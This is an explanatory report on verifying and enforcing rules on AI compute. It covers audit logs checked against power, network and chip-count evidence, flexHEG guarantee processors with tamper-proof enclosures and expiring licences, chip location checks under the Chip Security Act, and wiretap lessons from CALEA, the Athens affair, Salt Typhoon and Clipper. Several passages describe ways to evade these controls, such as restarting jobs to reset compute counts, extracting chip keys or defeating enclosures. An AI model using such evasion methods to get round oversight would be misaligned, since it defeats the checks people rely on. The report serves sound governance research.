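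Evidence of an undeclared use has to come from outside the company's own log. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the log accounts for 5 million and electricity measurements suggest that the chips were busy for 6.5 million, the company has to explain the other 1.5 million, which is enough to keep about 2,000 chips busy all month.

| Independent evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
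|---|---|---|
| Power or electric current | Chips working while the log shows them idle | Small jobs, within the margin of error |
| Network traffic at the site's boundary | Results leaving the site that match no logged job | Work whose results stay inside |
| Chip counts and sales records | Chips missing from the declared sites | What the declared chips were doing |

Chip counts matter because the other two measurements work only at sites the auditor knows about. MIRI likewise treats tracking the location of AI chips as one requirement for countries to check each other's promises.

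Researchers have begun testing whether the current a GPU draws can be used to verify what it was declared to be doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Some of the recordings include training during periods declared as ordinary inference, the kind of omission an auditor would want to find.

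Measurements of a whole site may be less precise. Lucid Computing is aiming for power-based estimates of computing within 10% of benchmark values, according to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. On a site with 10,000 chips, a 10% error is equivalent to 1,000 chips. Baker and colleagues therefore focus on activities that use thousands of chips for months, and warn that small deployments could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

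A mismatch also doesn't prove cheating. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya notes that a hash may fail to match because of cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. An international agreement could soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, but it will deter nobody if they excuse them all. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the rate of false alarms beforehand and agree on how an investigation would escalate. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification and going as far as temporarily pausing the computers in question, so an audit system may also need a working pause command.

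### What auditors could use soon

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The last three layers need little new technology, and governments could start on them fairly soon. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The three technical layers could give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until there is much more research and testing.

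Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking which international agreements countries could verify. They think countries could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, but not one that regulates what data centres compute. They expect that countries could verify the data-centre rules too after five years of serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to check.

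Harack and colleagues propose a two-stage plan for data centres. While the computers work, they produce cryptographic commitments to the data and code they use. Later, the operator brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and secured together. Software there checks whether the data match the commitments and comply with the rules, then releases only the result. The commitments could come from confidential computing on the chips or from new devices on the network. They estimate that network devices might take as little as several months to design and install, whereas a new chip feature would take several years to spread through the world's stock of chips.

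Cankaya and colleagues have designed, but not yet built, a device that would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre and send the auditor only the hashes. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would give the operator a copy of whatever the auditor receives, so the operator could confirm that no confidential data had leaked. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. The data centre would still need physical monitoring to ensure that no connection bypasses the device.

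Lucid Computing plans to test a complete system on 16 H100 chips over 18 months. A government-funded research institute would attack the system without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and would publish the failures. Such a test seems more useful now than another design. Lucid reports that the engineering firm Amodo reviewed the field and rated physical security and the secure installation of network devices as "not on track".

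If network devices prove practical, auditors won't need to wait for a new generation of chips, and there will be less reason to put special recorders into every chip. But the devices can't record anything that happens before they are installed. Developers can already hash their training data and weights with ordinary software. Without independent measurements, these records would be weaker evidence, but still much better than having none.

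### Storage, secrecy and lawsuits

Storage is cheap compared with AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues considered a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and assumed that records would take up a wasteful 200 bytes per token. A year's records would fill 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Keeping only the text, at roughly four bytes per token, would cut the storage cost to about €450,000. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' data for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it with a large model.

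Recording a training run can also slow it down. Under Shavit's assumptions, a run on 10,000 chips would take 1,000 snapshots a day. If each one stopped the whole run for a second, the run would lose about 1% of its time. With 100,000 chips, it would lose almost 12%. A larger run could take snapshots less often, because inspectors need to find only one of its many chips, but they would then have to check more chips.

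The content of the records is a bigger problem than their volume. Users' requests can include medical details or government secrets, and Baker and colleagues warn that just storing them may conflict with data protection rules. Some AI companies let customers choose "zero data retention", which rules out keeping a full record for auditors. Baker and colleagues suggest compromises such as deleting data after a few days, letting large customers store their own records, and exempting small customers.

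If records are deleted early, auditors can't use them to investigate a question that comes up years later. Keeping a random sample could help, because the number of records an auditor has to check doesn't depend on the size of the log. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a company misreports one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 random records will reveal it with 96% probability. To prevent the company from influencing the sample, Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor choose records from a list of hashes, without seeing the contents, and that the company then store only those records. Sampling would catch widespread misreporting, but probably not a single dangerous conversation. Training data and weights raise fewer privacy problems for users than conversations do and change less often, so it seems reasonable to keep them for years and most conversations for days.

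A complete log also exposes the company to lawsuits. An injured customer or a prosecutor could ask for the records, and published commitments would make it hard for the company to hand over an altered version. This helps the customer, but it gives companies, especially those with the most to hide, a reason to record as little as the law allows. Voluntary logging would therefore probably be weakest where auditors need it most. Legislators could require a minimum set of records, or reduce penalties for companies that keep good ones.

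### Is a running log an unused power?

The recording runs every day, so only the power to open the records can go unused. Cankaya's version also needs continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Customers who know that a company stores their conversations may ask different questions.

Somebody has to check occasionally that the records can still be opened, because key-holders lose keys and old software stops working. A developer could do this without exposing customer data by training a small model on public data, sealing its training records, and asking the key-holders to open them a year later.

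How long the real records can stay sealed depends on what they are for. The key-holders can leave a log meant to explain accidents sealed until one happens. Inspectors need to open a log that enforces a treaty regularly, because it gives them no chance of catching cheaters if they never look at it. Cankaya argues that the threat of detection deters cheating when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the expected gain from cheating.

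## AI chips shipped with rules that can be added later

A chip maker could build in the means to enforce rules and leave the rules themselves for later. Such a chip could stop a training run that broke a limit, whereas a log could only show an auditor that the company had broken it. The most fully worked-out design of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a series of three reports on it in 2025. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the engineering.

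A buyer could use a flexHEG chip for any job, as with today's chips. If governments later agreed to cap the size of training runs, a signed software update would add the cap, provided enough authorised parties approved it. The hardware needed to enforce the cap would be in the chip from the day of sale.

### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors what the AI chip does and checks it against the current rules. The check happens on the device, so the developer doesn't have to show its model or data to an inspector. If a job complies, the guarantee processor can issue a signed certificate for the developer to show to others. It can also block a job if it controls something the AI chip needs.

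Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, an arrangement they call an interlock. There it can inspect or stop the flow without relying on the chip's internal design, which is usually a trade secret. It can also inspect the traffic between the thousands of chips in a large training run. This reveals more about the job than the work of a single chip, which mostly multiplies tables of numbers and looks much the same whatever the job is for. The guarantee processors would encrypt the traffic and hold the keys, so a chip could exchange data only with approved partners.

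Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between neighbouring Nvidia H100 chips takes computing power equal to about 3% of a chip's capacity, and encrypting the slower connection to the wider network takes 0.5%. The guarantee processor could also recompute a random sample of the chip's results to check that the chip did what the developer declared. For that, the processor would ideally have about 1/192 of the computing power of one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

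### The enclosure

The rules would be useless if the owner could disconnect the guarantee processor, so a secure enclosure protects it. If inspectors only want to check past use, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough. A guarantee about future use requires an enclosure that ruins the chip before an attacker gets through, because a government that openly abandons a treaty won't care about leaving traces. In one design, sensors monitor a conductive mesh around the chip, and a break in the mesh triggers capacitors that burn out the circuits.

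Heat and repairs make it difficult to seal AI chips in an enclosure that nobody may open. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through while keeping tools out. AI hardware also breaks often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware problems. Technicians couldn't replace a failed part inside a sealed enclosure. An operator could seal spare chips inside, or seal each chip separately, but separate enclosures would take longer to design.

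Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate. That cost matters more when an attack requires opening many chips. If opening one chip took $10,000 and a day in a laboratory, someone trying to steal a model might need to open only one. A state that wanted to free 100,000 chips from a rule would need a billion dollars and, with 100 laboratory stations, almost three years.

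### Who can change the rules

Each guarantee processor stores a list of authorised signers and the number of signatures an update needs. It installs an update if enough different signers on the list have signed it. A small change to an existing limit might need a simple majority of signers, while a new operating system might need a larger majority. An update can also change the list of signers, so one government could start the scheme and share control with others later.

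In *flexHEG*, a talk on what such hardware must guarantee, the AI researcher Dalrymple (2025), better known as davidad, divided control between the chip's owner and a governing authority. He wanted owners to be sure that no future update could expose their data or corrupt their results. The authority could forbid certain computations even if the owner resisted, but only under disclosed policies, and it could have no secret way to shut down someone's operation. Signers should also be able to give up a power permanently, so that others could rely on their promises.

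These requirements rule out a hidden backdoor, but they still leave the authority with a great deal of power. It could publish a rule that stopped every chip in one country without breaking the ban on secret controls, so the choice of signers matters as much as disclosure.

Dalrymple also wanted the authority to be able to change policies perhaps every ten minutes, so that it could respond to an AI catastrophe. But an owner could decline to install an update. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose an expiring licence that names the oldest version of the rules still allowed. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months, so a rule that must take effect within ten minutes needs licences that last about ten minutes.

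The signers might take longer to approve a rule than the chips take to apply it. Seven governments are unlikely to study and sign an emergency rule in ten minutes, so they would have to agree on it beforehand or give a few officials a narrow emergency power.

The designers could also guarantee owners a minimum, such as reduced performance that no later update could take away. The authority could restrict very little if this minimum were generous, and owners would gain almost nothing if it were low. Petrie and Aarne add that nobody could patch a security flaw in this protected version without the owners' cooperation.

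### One rule, from proposal to enforcement

Suppose nine governments control the updates, and any six can approve an update. The governments want to prevent training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but companies bought their chips two years ago, when there was no such limit.

Engineers write the limit as code and publish it. Chip owners and outside experts test it on ordinary jobs to see how often it blocks them by mistake. Six governments then sign the final version. Owners download it, or carry it on a drive into data centres that have no internet connection, and each guarantee processor checks the signatures. New licences require at least this version, so a chip without it stops when its current licence runs out.

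The guarantee processors have to count calculations across thousands of chips, and simply adding the chips' totals together can count the same work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. The true total is 3,000 FLOP. But if each chip keeps only a running total, the first chip adds the second chip's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and records 5,000.

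In the proposed solution, each guarantee processor keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and attaches the list to everything it sends. The recipient compares this list with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip, so it never counts the same work twice. A list covering a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange. When the entries add up to 10²⁶, the guarantee processors halt the job.

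A developer could try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a "new" job whose count starts at zero. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or delay the data. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

An honest developer who wanted to continue training a model from another data centre would need an auditor or would face the same wait. Small amounts of data could enter freely as long as the guarantee processors kept a tally. Even so, a rule about the largest training runs would change how developers of much smaller models move their data.

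The counting method is still a sketch, and it assumes that each guarantee processor can measure its own chip's work accurately.

The owner pays for the extra hardware even before any rule is added. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a 1–2% cost increase would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with strong support from political or company leaders. On a $10 billion data centre, that would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. These figures are what buyers might tolerate, and the real cost could be higher.

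### Firmware, added hardware or new silicon

Engineers could add these abilities to AI chips in several ways. The faster ones are generally less secure.

| Route | Security | What it needs | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the computer that manages the chips | Can document what ran, but can't stop the owner from running something else | Security features already on sale | Soonest |
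| Firmware, the built-in code that operates a chip or component | Harder to replace, because the device checks the maker's signature; a well-timed voltage glitch can defeat that check on unprotected devices | The manufacturer's help | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Hardware added to existing machines | Easier to disconnect or to feed false data | A new network card or plug-in device, and an enclosure | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
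| Circuits integrated into new chips | Best access to the chip's data, and hardest to remove | A redesign by each leading chip maker | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips |

For integrated circuits, Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take 1–4 years, and that older chips would then take 2.7–3.9 years to stop being useful in frontier development. The first period starts when a manufacturer begins work on the change. If that happened in December 2026, the process would finish between about mid-2030 and late 2034, or later if growth in the chip stock slowed.

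They don't give a separate price for each route. Firmware would probably be cheapest per chip because it needs no new parts. Adding hardware means paying to make and install the parts, and designing a new chip ties up scarce engineers for years.

Developing a working prototype would be cheap by comparison. Petrie and Aarne propose an outside project costing $10–100 million, and their estimates for its four parts add up to very roughly 50–90 person-years of work.

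The prototype would focus on the network card, which links the chips in one machine to those in others. It already sits on an important data path, and other companies can make a replacement, as Amazon does for its Nvidia systems. But the big cloud companies have built their own security and network management around these cards, so switching would be expensive.

The less secure routes may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company that cheats has to keep its employees quiet. This safeguard can fail, and Petrie and Aarne point to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees took part. A state can use hundreds of specialists to cheat and classify the whole operation, so an agreement between rival states probably needs more secure hardware.

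### Designs that rivals could trust

The guarantee processor's makers would publish its design so that anyone could search it for backdoors. Outsiders would also need to check that the factory had followed the design, which they could do by scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with it.

A published design can still hide a deliberate weakness. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention the long-running speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the parts together and justify every choice to each other. If the countries can't cooperate that closely, each of two blocs could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed.

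With this arrangement, neither bloc could secretly let a forbidden job through, but either could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. With three processors and a majority vote, no single maker could do that, although two could still collude. Redundancy also costs money, and Aarne and Petrie imagine the overhead rising from 5% to 10%.

### Licences that expire

Licences are optional on a flexHEG chip. A chip that needs no licence and has no rules installed would run any job indefinitely. If the chip does need a licence, the issuer can restrict its owner by not renewing it.

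Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might add such licences to some existing chips. Each licence would be a small signed file that could arrive by any route, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. It would need a reliable clock, though, because if it measured only its hours of use, an owner could leave it idle and save its permission for later.

Longer licences keep many more chips running when the issuer's system fails. Suppose licences last three months, their expiry dates are spread evenly, and owners renew on the last day. If the system fails for two weeks, about one chip in six will have stopped by the end. If owners renew a month early, no chips will stop. With ten-minute licences, every chip would stop within ten minutes of the failure.

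A government could combine long licences with a separate stop command for emergencies. An owner might block the command, but the chips would still stop when the licence ran out. This seems a better compromise than making every chip depend on constant renewal, unless the danger develops so quickly that a blocked command would be disastrous.

### Nvidia and China

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia responded in August that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. It argued that such controls would give hackers and hostile governments a way into the chips, and cited the Clipper chip, a failed American attempt in the 1990s to build government access into encrypted telephones.

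FlexHEG's advocates would agree with Nvidia about secret backdoors. Nvidia's argument is weaker against a published mechanism that needs several signatures, but it still applies. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that attackers might steal the signing keys, or that a state might sabotage AI chips through a hidden flaw. The sabotage could be as subtle as occasional errors that slow a rival's research.

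Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. A Chinese customer has to worry about any American control over its chips, secret or not, and a public list of American signers would confirm that worry. The H20 affair suggests that suspicion alone can hurt a manufacturer, since Nvidia had to defend a chip that it said contained no such control. Discussing latent options in exported hardware can therefore hurt the manufacturer even if nobody builds one.

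### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is an American bill to detect the smuggling of AI chips to China and other restricted destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill. That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible detection mechanisms. Within a year, exported AI chips would need a mechanism that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted them.

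Commerce could choose among several methods:

- inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually American, that it still has all its chips
- location checks over a network, using software or firmware
- other methods that give similarly strong evidence

Some of these need no change to the chip. The requirements would apply only to data-centre chips outside the United States, and the Commerce Department could waive them if they hurt American competitiveness.

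Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticised the March version because it provided for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand, so Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. The June amendment kept the word "periodic" and gave Commerce more discretion. The March version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June version required it only as far as Commerce's own recommendations supported it.

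The June amendment also bars reading the Act as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The amendment also bars reading the Act as requiring location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

The clause means the Act can't be read as obliging Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't plainly forbid Commerce from requiring one, and it doesn't change the department's other export powers. The amendment also tells Commerce to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips and allows it to require improved mechanisms later. A future Commerce Secretary might argue that a remote lock is one of these mechanisms. Chip makers would reply that the clause shows Congress didn't intend this, and a court might have to decide.

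The Act gained support during the autumn. In July, Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) had reported that Beijing denounced the plan to add it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. In November, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a spy scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing agreement in Congress on limiting chip exports to China. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three bills in the final package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*.

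The text of the package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. According to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), the package would limit shipments of certain chips to China to half the number delivered to users in the United States, and would require Commerce to refuse export licences for the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia and several other countries. RIA Novosti's account doesn't cover location checks or kill switches, so it doesn't show whether the June clause survived the negotiations. If negotiators dropped the clause, Commerce would be freer to propose a remote lock, even if the Act didn't mention one.

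### Are location checks a latent option?

A network location check estimates how far away a chip is by timing its reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. That rules out mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

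Chip makers and some lawmakers disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has disputed that a mandate is feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, has argued that the technology is available and that much of it is already in Nvidia's chips. The MIRI inventory of ways to halt AI partly supports the industry's position, because it put chips that report their own location in its lowest readiness category.

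Both sides could be partly right. Timing a signed reply is fairly simple, but stopping a well-equipped smuggler from extracting the chip's secret key and answering from a different machine in Singapore is much harder. The check would still help against ordinary smugglers. A stolen chip that stayed offline would not answer, and the Commerce Department could require companies to report missed replies.

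Location checks of this kind are an active control because they run regularly from the day the owner installs the chip. The June amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. Customers lose some privacy even if no one finds a smuggled chip. A failed check gives officials a reason to investigate but doesn't stop the chip from working, and any punishment comes through the courts or the export system.

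Dalrymple described a less intrusive version in which satellites would broadcast signed signals and an antenna would pass them to the chip through a one-way link. The chip could work out its location without reporting it, and use that location only if a disclosed rule required it to. Until such a rule existed, this would come much closer to a latent option than regular server checks would.

Either version could later become a geofence, because engineers would need only to add a rule that stops the chip when proof of its location is missing. On a flexHEG chip, that rule would need signatures from enough of the authorised parties. On an ordinary chip with location firmware, the manufacturer could sign the update alone, and a government might be able to order the manufacturer to do so.

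## Wiretap access built into telephone networks

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) has required American telephone companies to build wiretap access into their networks. Courts could already authorise wiretaps, but Congress worried that new telephone technology would stop police from carrying them out. Because the requirement is decades old, there is a long record of what can go wrong with a built-in capability. Critics of AI kill switches and chip controls often cite a related scheme, the Clipper chip of 1993, as proof that built-in access is a weakness attackers will find.

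### A duty to be able to listen

CALEA gives carriers four duties, which stand in U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*. A carrier must be able to:

- pick out one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, without including anyone else's
- pick out records of whom the subscriber calls and who calls them, if those records are reasonably available
- deliver both to the government at a place away from the carrier's premises
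- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's privacy and keeping the interception secret

The government still needs a court order or other lawful authorisation for each interception, and that authority comes from other laws. CALEA therefore does little more than require carriers to be able to carry out interceptions.

Congress barred law enforcement officials from using the Act to require a particular design or ban a new feature. Industry associations write technical standards for meeting these duties, and a carrier that follows them counts as compliant. Anyone who thinks a standard is inadequate can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to set a better one. This arrangement let engineers revise a standard as networks changed without waiting for Congress.

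Even with a warrant, a police officer can't start one of these wiretaps alone. A section printed with the U.S. Code's *Notices of capacity requirements* requires the "affirmative intervention" of a carrier employee for an interception inside the carrier's switching premises. The AI equivalent would be an order that a developer's staff check and then carry out, rather than a button in a government office.

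The law makes a large exception for encryption. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. If two customers encrypt a call themselves, the carrier only has to hand over the scrambled signal. Congress accepted that some wiretaps would produce nothing readable. A similar exception in an AI law would make a developer responsible for shutting down the copies of a model that it runs itself, but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

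The duties took effect in October 1998, four years after the law passed. Carriers that couldn't comply using available technology could ask the FCC for extensions of up to two years, and the FCC moved the whole industry's deadline to June 2000. The Act authorised $500 million of public money to modify equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995. If the government declined to pay for a change, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves, so the $500 million is a poor guide to the total cost.

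Exempting old equipment leaves a bigger gap in telephone networks than it would in AI, because telephone exchanges can run for decades. Today's chips will soon be a small share of all AI chips if sales keep growing at their recent pace.

CALEA later spread to new services without another vote in Congress. The law exempts information services, but it lets the FCC cover a service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service if doing so is in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used this provision to cover broadband companies that run their own networks and internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network (FCC, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats*, 2025). This was at most mild function creep, because the law covered more services but its purpose stayed the same. A shutdown duty written for today's largest AI companies could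 expand in the same way if the law gave a regulator similar discretion.

### The Vodafone Greece wiretaps

From August 2004 to March 2005, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007) reconstructed the break-in from parliamentary testimony and technical documents, but they could not establish who was responsible.

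The Swedish company Ericsson supplied Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect calls. Ericsson's wiretap system had two parts. Software inside the switch copied a call and sent the copy to the police, and staff entered each wiretap request in a separate management program. Each part kept its own list, so an auditor could compare the two and find wiretaps with no matching request, which were probably illegal.

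A software upgrade in early 2003 put the copying software into Vodafone's switches, although Vodafone had not bought the management program. Ericsson mentioned this in a letter that came with the upgrade, so Vodafone could have known. But the company wasn't using the function and probably saw little reason to guard it. A Greek decree on procedures for lawful interception took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered technicians to remove the intruders' software.

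The intruders installed that software shortly before the Athens Olympics by changing 29 blocks of code in the switches while they were running. Their program, equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code, used Ericsson's copying software to send each conversation to a "shadow" phone. It kept the tapped numbers in a hidden part of the memory and removed its own blocks from the list of active programs. The intruders could turn off the switch's log by typing six spaces after an ordinary command.

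In January 2005 the wiretappers updated their program, which accidentally stopped some text messages from being delivered. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the tapped numbers in one of the copies the switch regularly makes of its own programs and data.

Vodafone quickly disabled the program, which almost certainly warned the intruders and gave them time to switch off the shadow phones before the police could locate them. The switches had kept their transaction logs for only five days, to leave space for billing data. During the investigation, Vodafone wiped the access logs on two servers in an upgrade and destroyed the visitor books for the relevant period when their six-month retention limit expired. A Greek regulator later fined the company €76 million.

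The built-in capability helped the intruders because they didn't have to write the part of the program that copies calls, though they still had to get into the switches and write the rest of a sophisticated program. Spinellis, in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, notes that the American security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin took the case as evidence that interception features invite abuse. Bellovin also stressed logging and procedure, which Spinellis found badly lacking at Vodafone.

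Buying the management program might not have exposed the intruders. Comparing the two lists could have caught an employee who set up an illegal wiretap in the normal way, but the intruders kept the numbers they tapped off the switch's official list, so the two lists might well have matched. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest protecting logs with a separate monitoring computer that runs its own software, so that an intruder who controls the switch can't alter the evidence, and the same precaution makes sense for AI.

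### What Salt Typhoon reached

In September 2024, it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, had broken into American telephone and internet companies. The FCC's 2025 order counts at least eight, while *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) counts nine or more, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen.

Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the intruders also reached the systems carriers use to handle wiretap requests. According to an FBI notice from April 2025, the group stole call records, obtained a limited number of private communications, and copied "select information subject to court-ordered US law enforcement requests". An earlier joint statement by the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, listed much the same losses.

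Information about wiretaps is especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it can reveal which of its spies the United States has discovered. CPO Magazine raised this concern about another breach, which affected the FBI's surveillance systems and became public in 2026. The hackers got in through the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's supplier. Their methods resembled Salt Typhoon's, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations*, but it was unclear whether the two were connected.

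The official accounts don't show that Salt Typhoon entered the telephone networks through the wiretap systems. A senior FBI official said in December 2024 that those systems were one of several targets and that the group's aims were "much broader", according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The FCC found that the attackers had used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, so the carriers' poor security exposed the wiretap systems along with other systems.

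Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence against built-in access than the Athens case. Even without CALEA, the group could have stolen call records, which carriers keep for billing, and carriers would still have had court orders on file. But standard interception systems may have gathered the sensitive information in places that were easier to find.

In November 2025 the FCC acknowledged that attackers were still exploiting some of the vulnerabilities. A month later, Senator Mark Warner said he believed Salt Typhoon was "still inside" and that intelligence agencies had given him conflicting assessments (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*, 2025). In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, described the threats from the group as "still very much ongoing" (CyberScoop, *FBI*, 2026).

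T-Mobile largely escaped because it noticed the intrusion early. Finding the compromised system was much harder than disconnecting it. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that after months of searching for suspicious activity, the company's cybersecurity chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the system's cable.

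### Who has to protect the access?

In January 2025, five days before the Biden administration ended, the FCC ruled that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It based the ruling on the section that requires an employee to activate each wiretap. The FCC reasoned that if only authorised interceptions may take place, carriers must prevent all others, and that they were unlikely to do so without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws.

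Under new leadership, the FCC withdrew the ruling in November 2025. It argued that the section applies only to interceptions within a carrier's switching premises, and only to communications captured in transit, so it doesn't cover stored data or the rest of the network. It also considered the ruling too vague to help carriers decide which flaws to fix first. Carriers had meanwhile promised to patch equipment faster and share more information about threats.

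The privacy group EPIC (2025) had urged the FCC to keep the January ruling. Gomez (2025) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the attack had shown how few incentives companies have to deal with such vulnerabilities. In a statement on the rollback, Senator Maria Cantwell's office complained that AT&T and Verizon had given her no evidence that the intruders were gone (Senate Commerce Committee, *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*).

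The FCC's second reading of the statute seems closer to the text, which contains the words "within its switching premises". But under that reading, American carriers have a detailed federal duty to make interception possible, while much of the protection of the surrounding network depends on voluntary promises and more general rules.

Congress might have corrected this earlier if it had known more. In June 2022 a report for CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's telephone networks, but the agency kept it from the public for four years. In a statement that Gallagher quotes, Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing the report early would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the attacks. Legislators who write a capability duty for AI should probably include the security duty in the same law, because CALEA shows how hard it can be to read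 one into the text 30 years later.

### What Blaze found in the Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to give telephone users strong encryption while leaving the police a way to listen. *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (National Law Review, 2026) describes Clipper as a module for all telecommunications equipment. But NIST, the government's standards agency, called it strictly voluntary for the private sector in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. Technology companies and civil liberties groups campaigned against the chip, and by 1996 the plan was effectively over.

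Each chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy. For each call, the two chips used a temporary session key. The sending chip encrypted the session key with its own secret key and sent the result in a 128-bit message called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). The LEAF also contained the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a LEAF with a valid checksum. Police who intercepted the call could read the serial number, ask the agencies for the two halves of the chip's key, and recover the session key.

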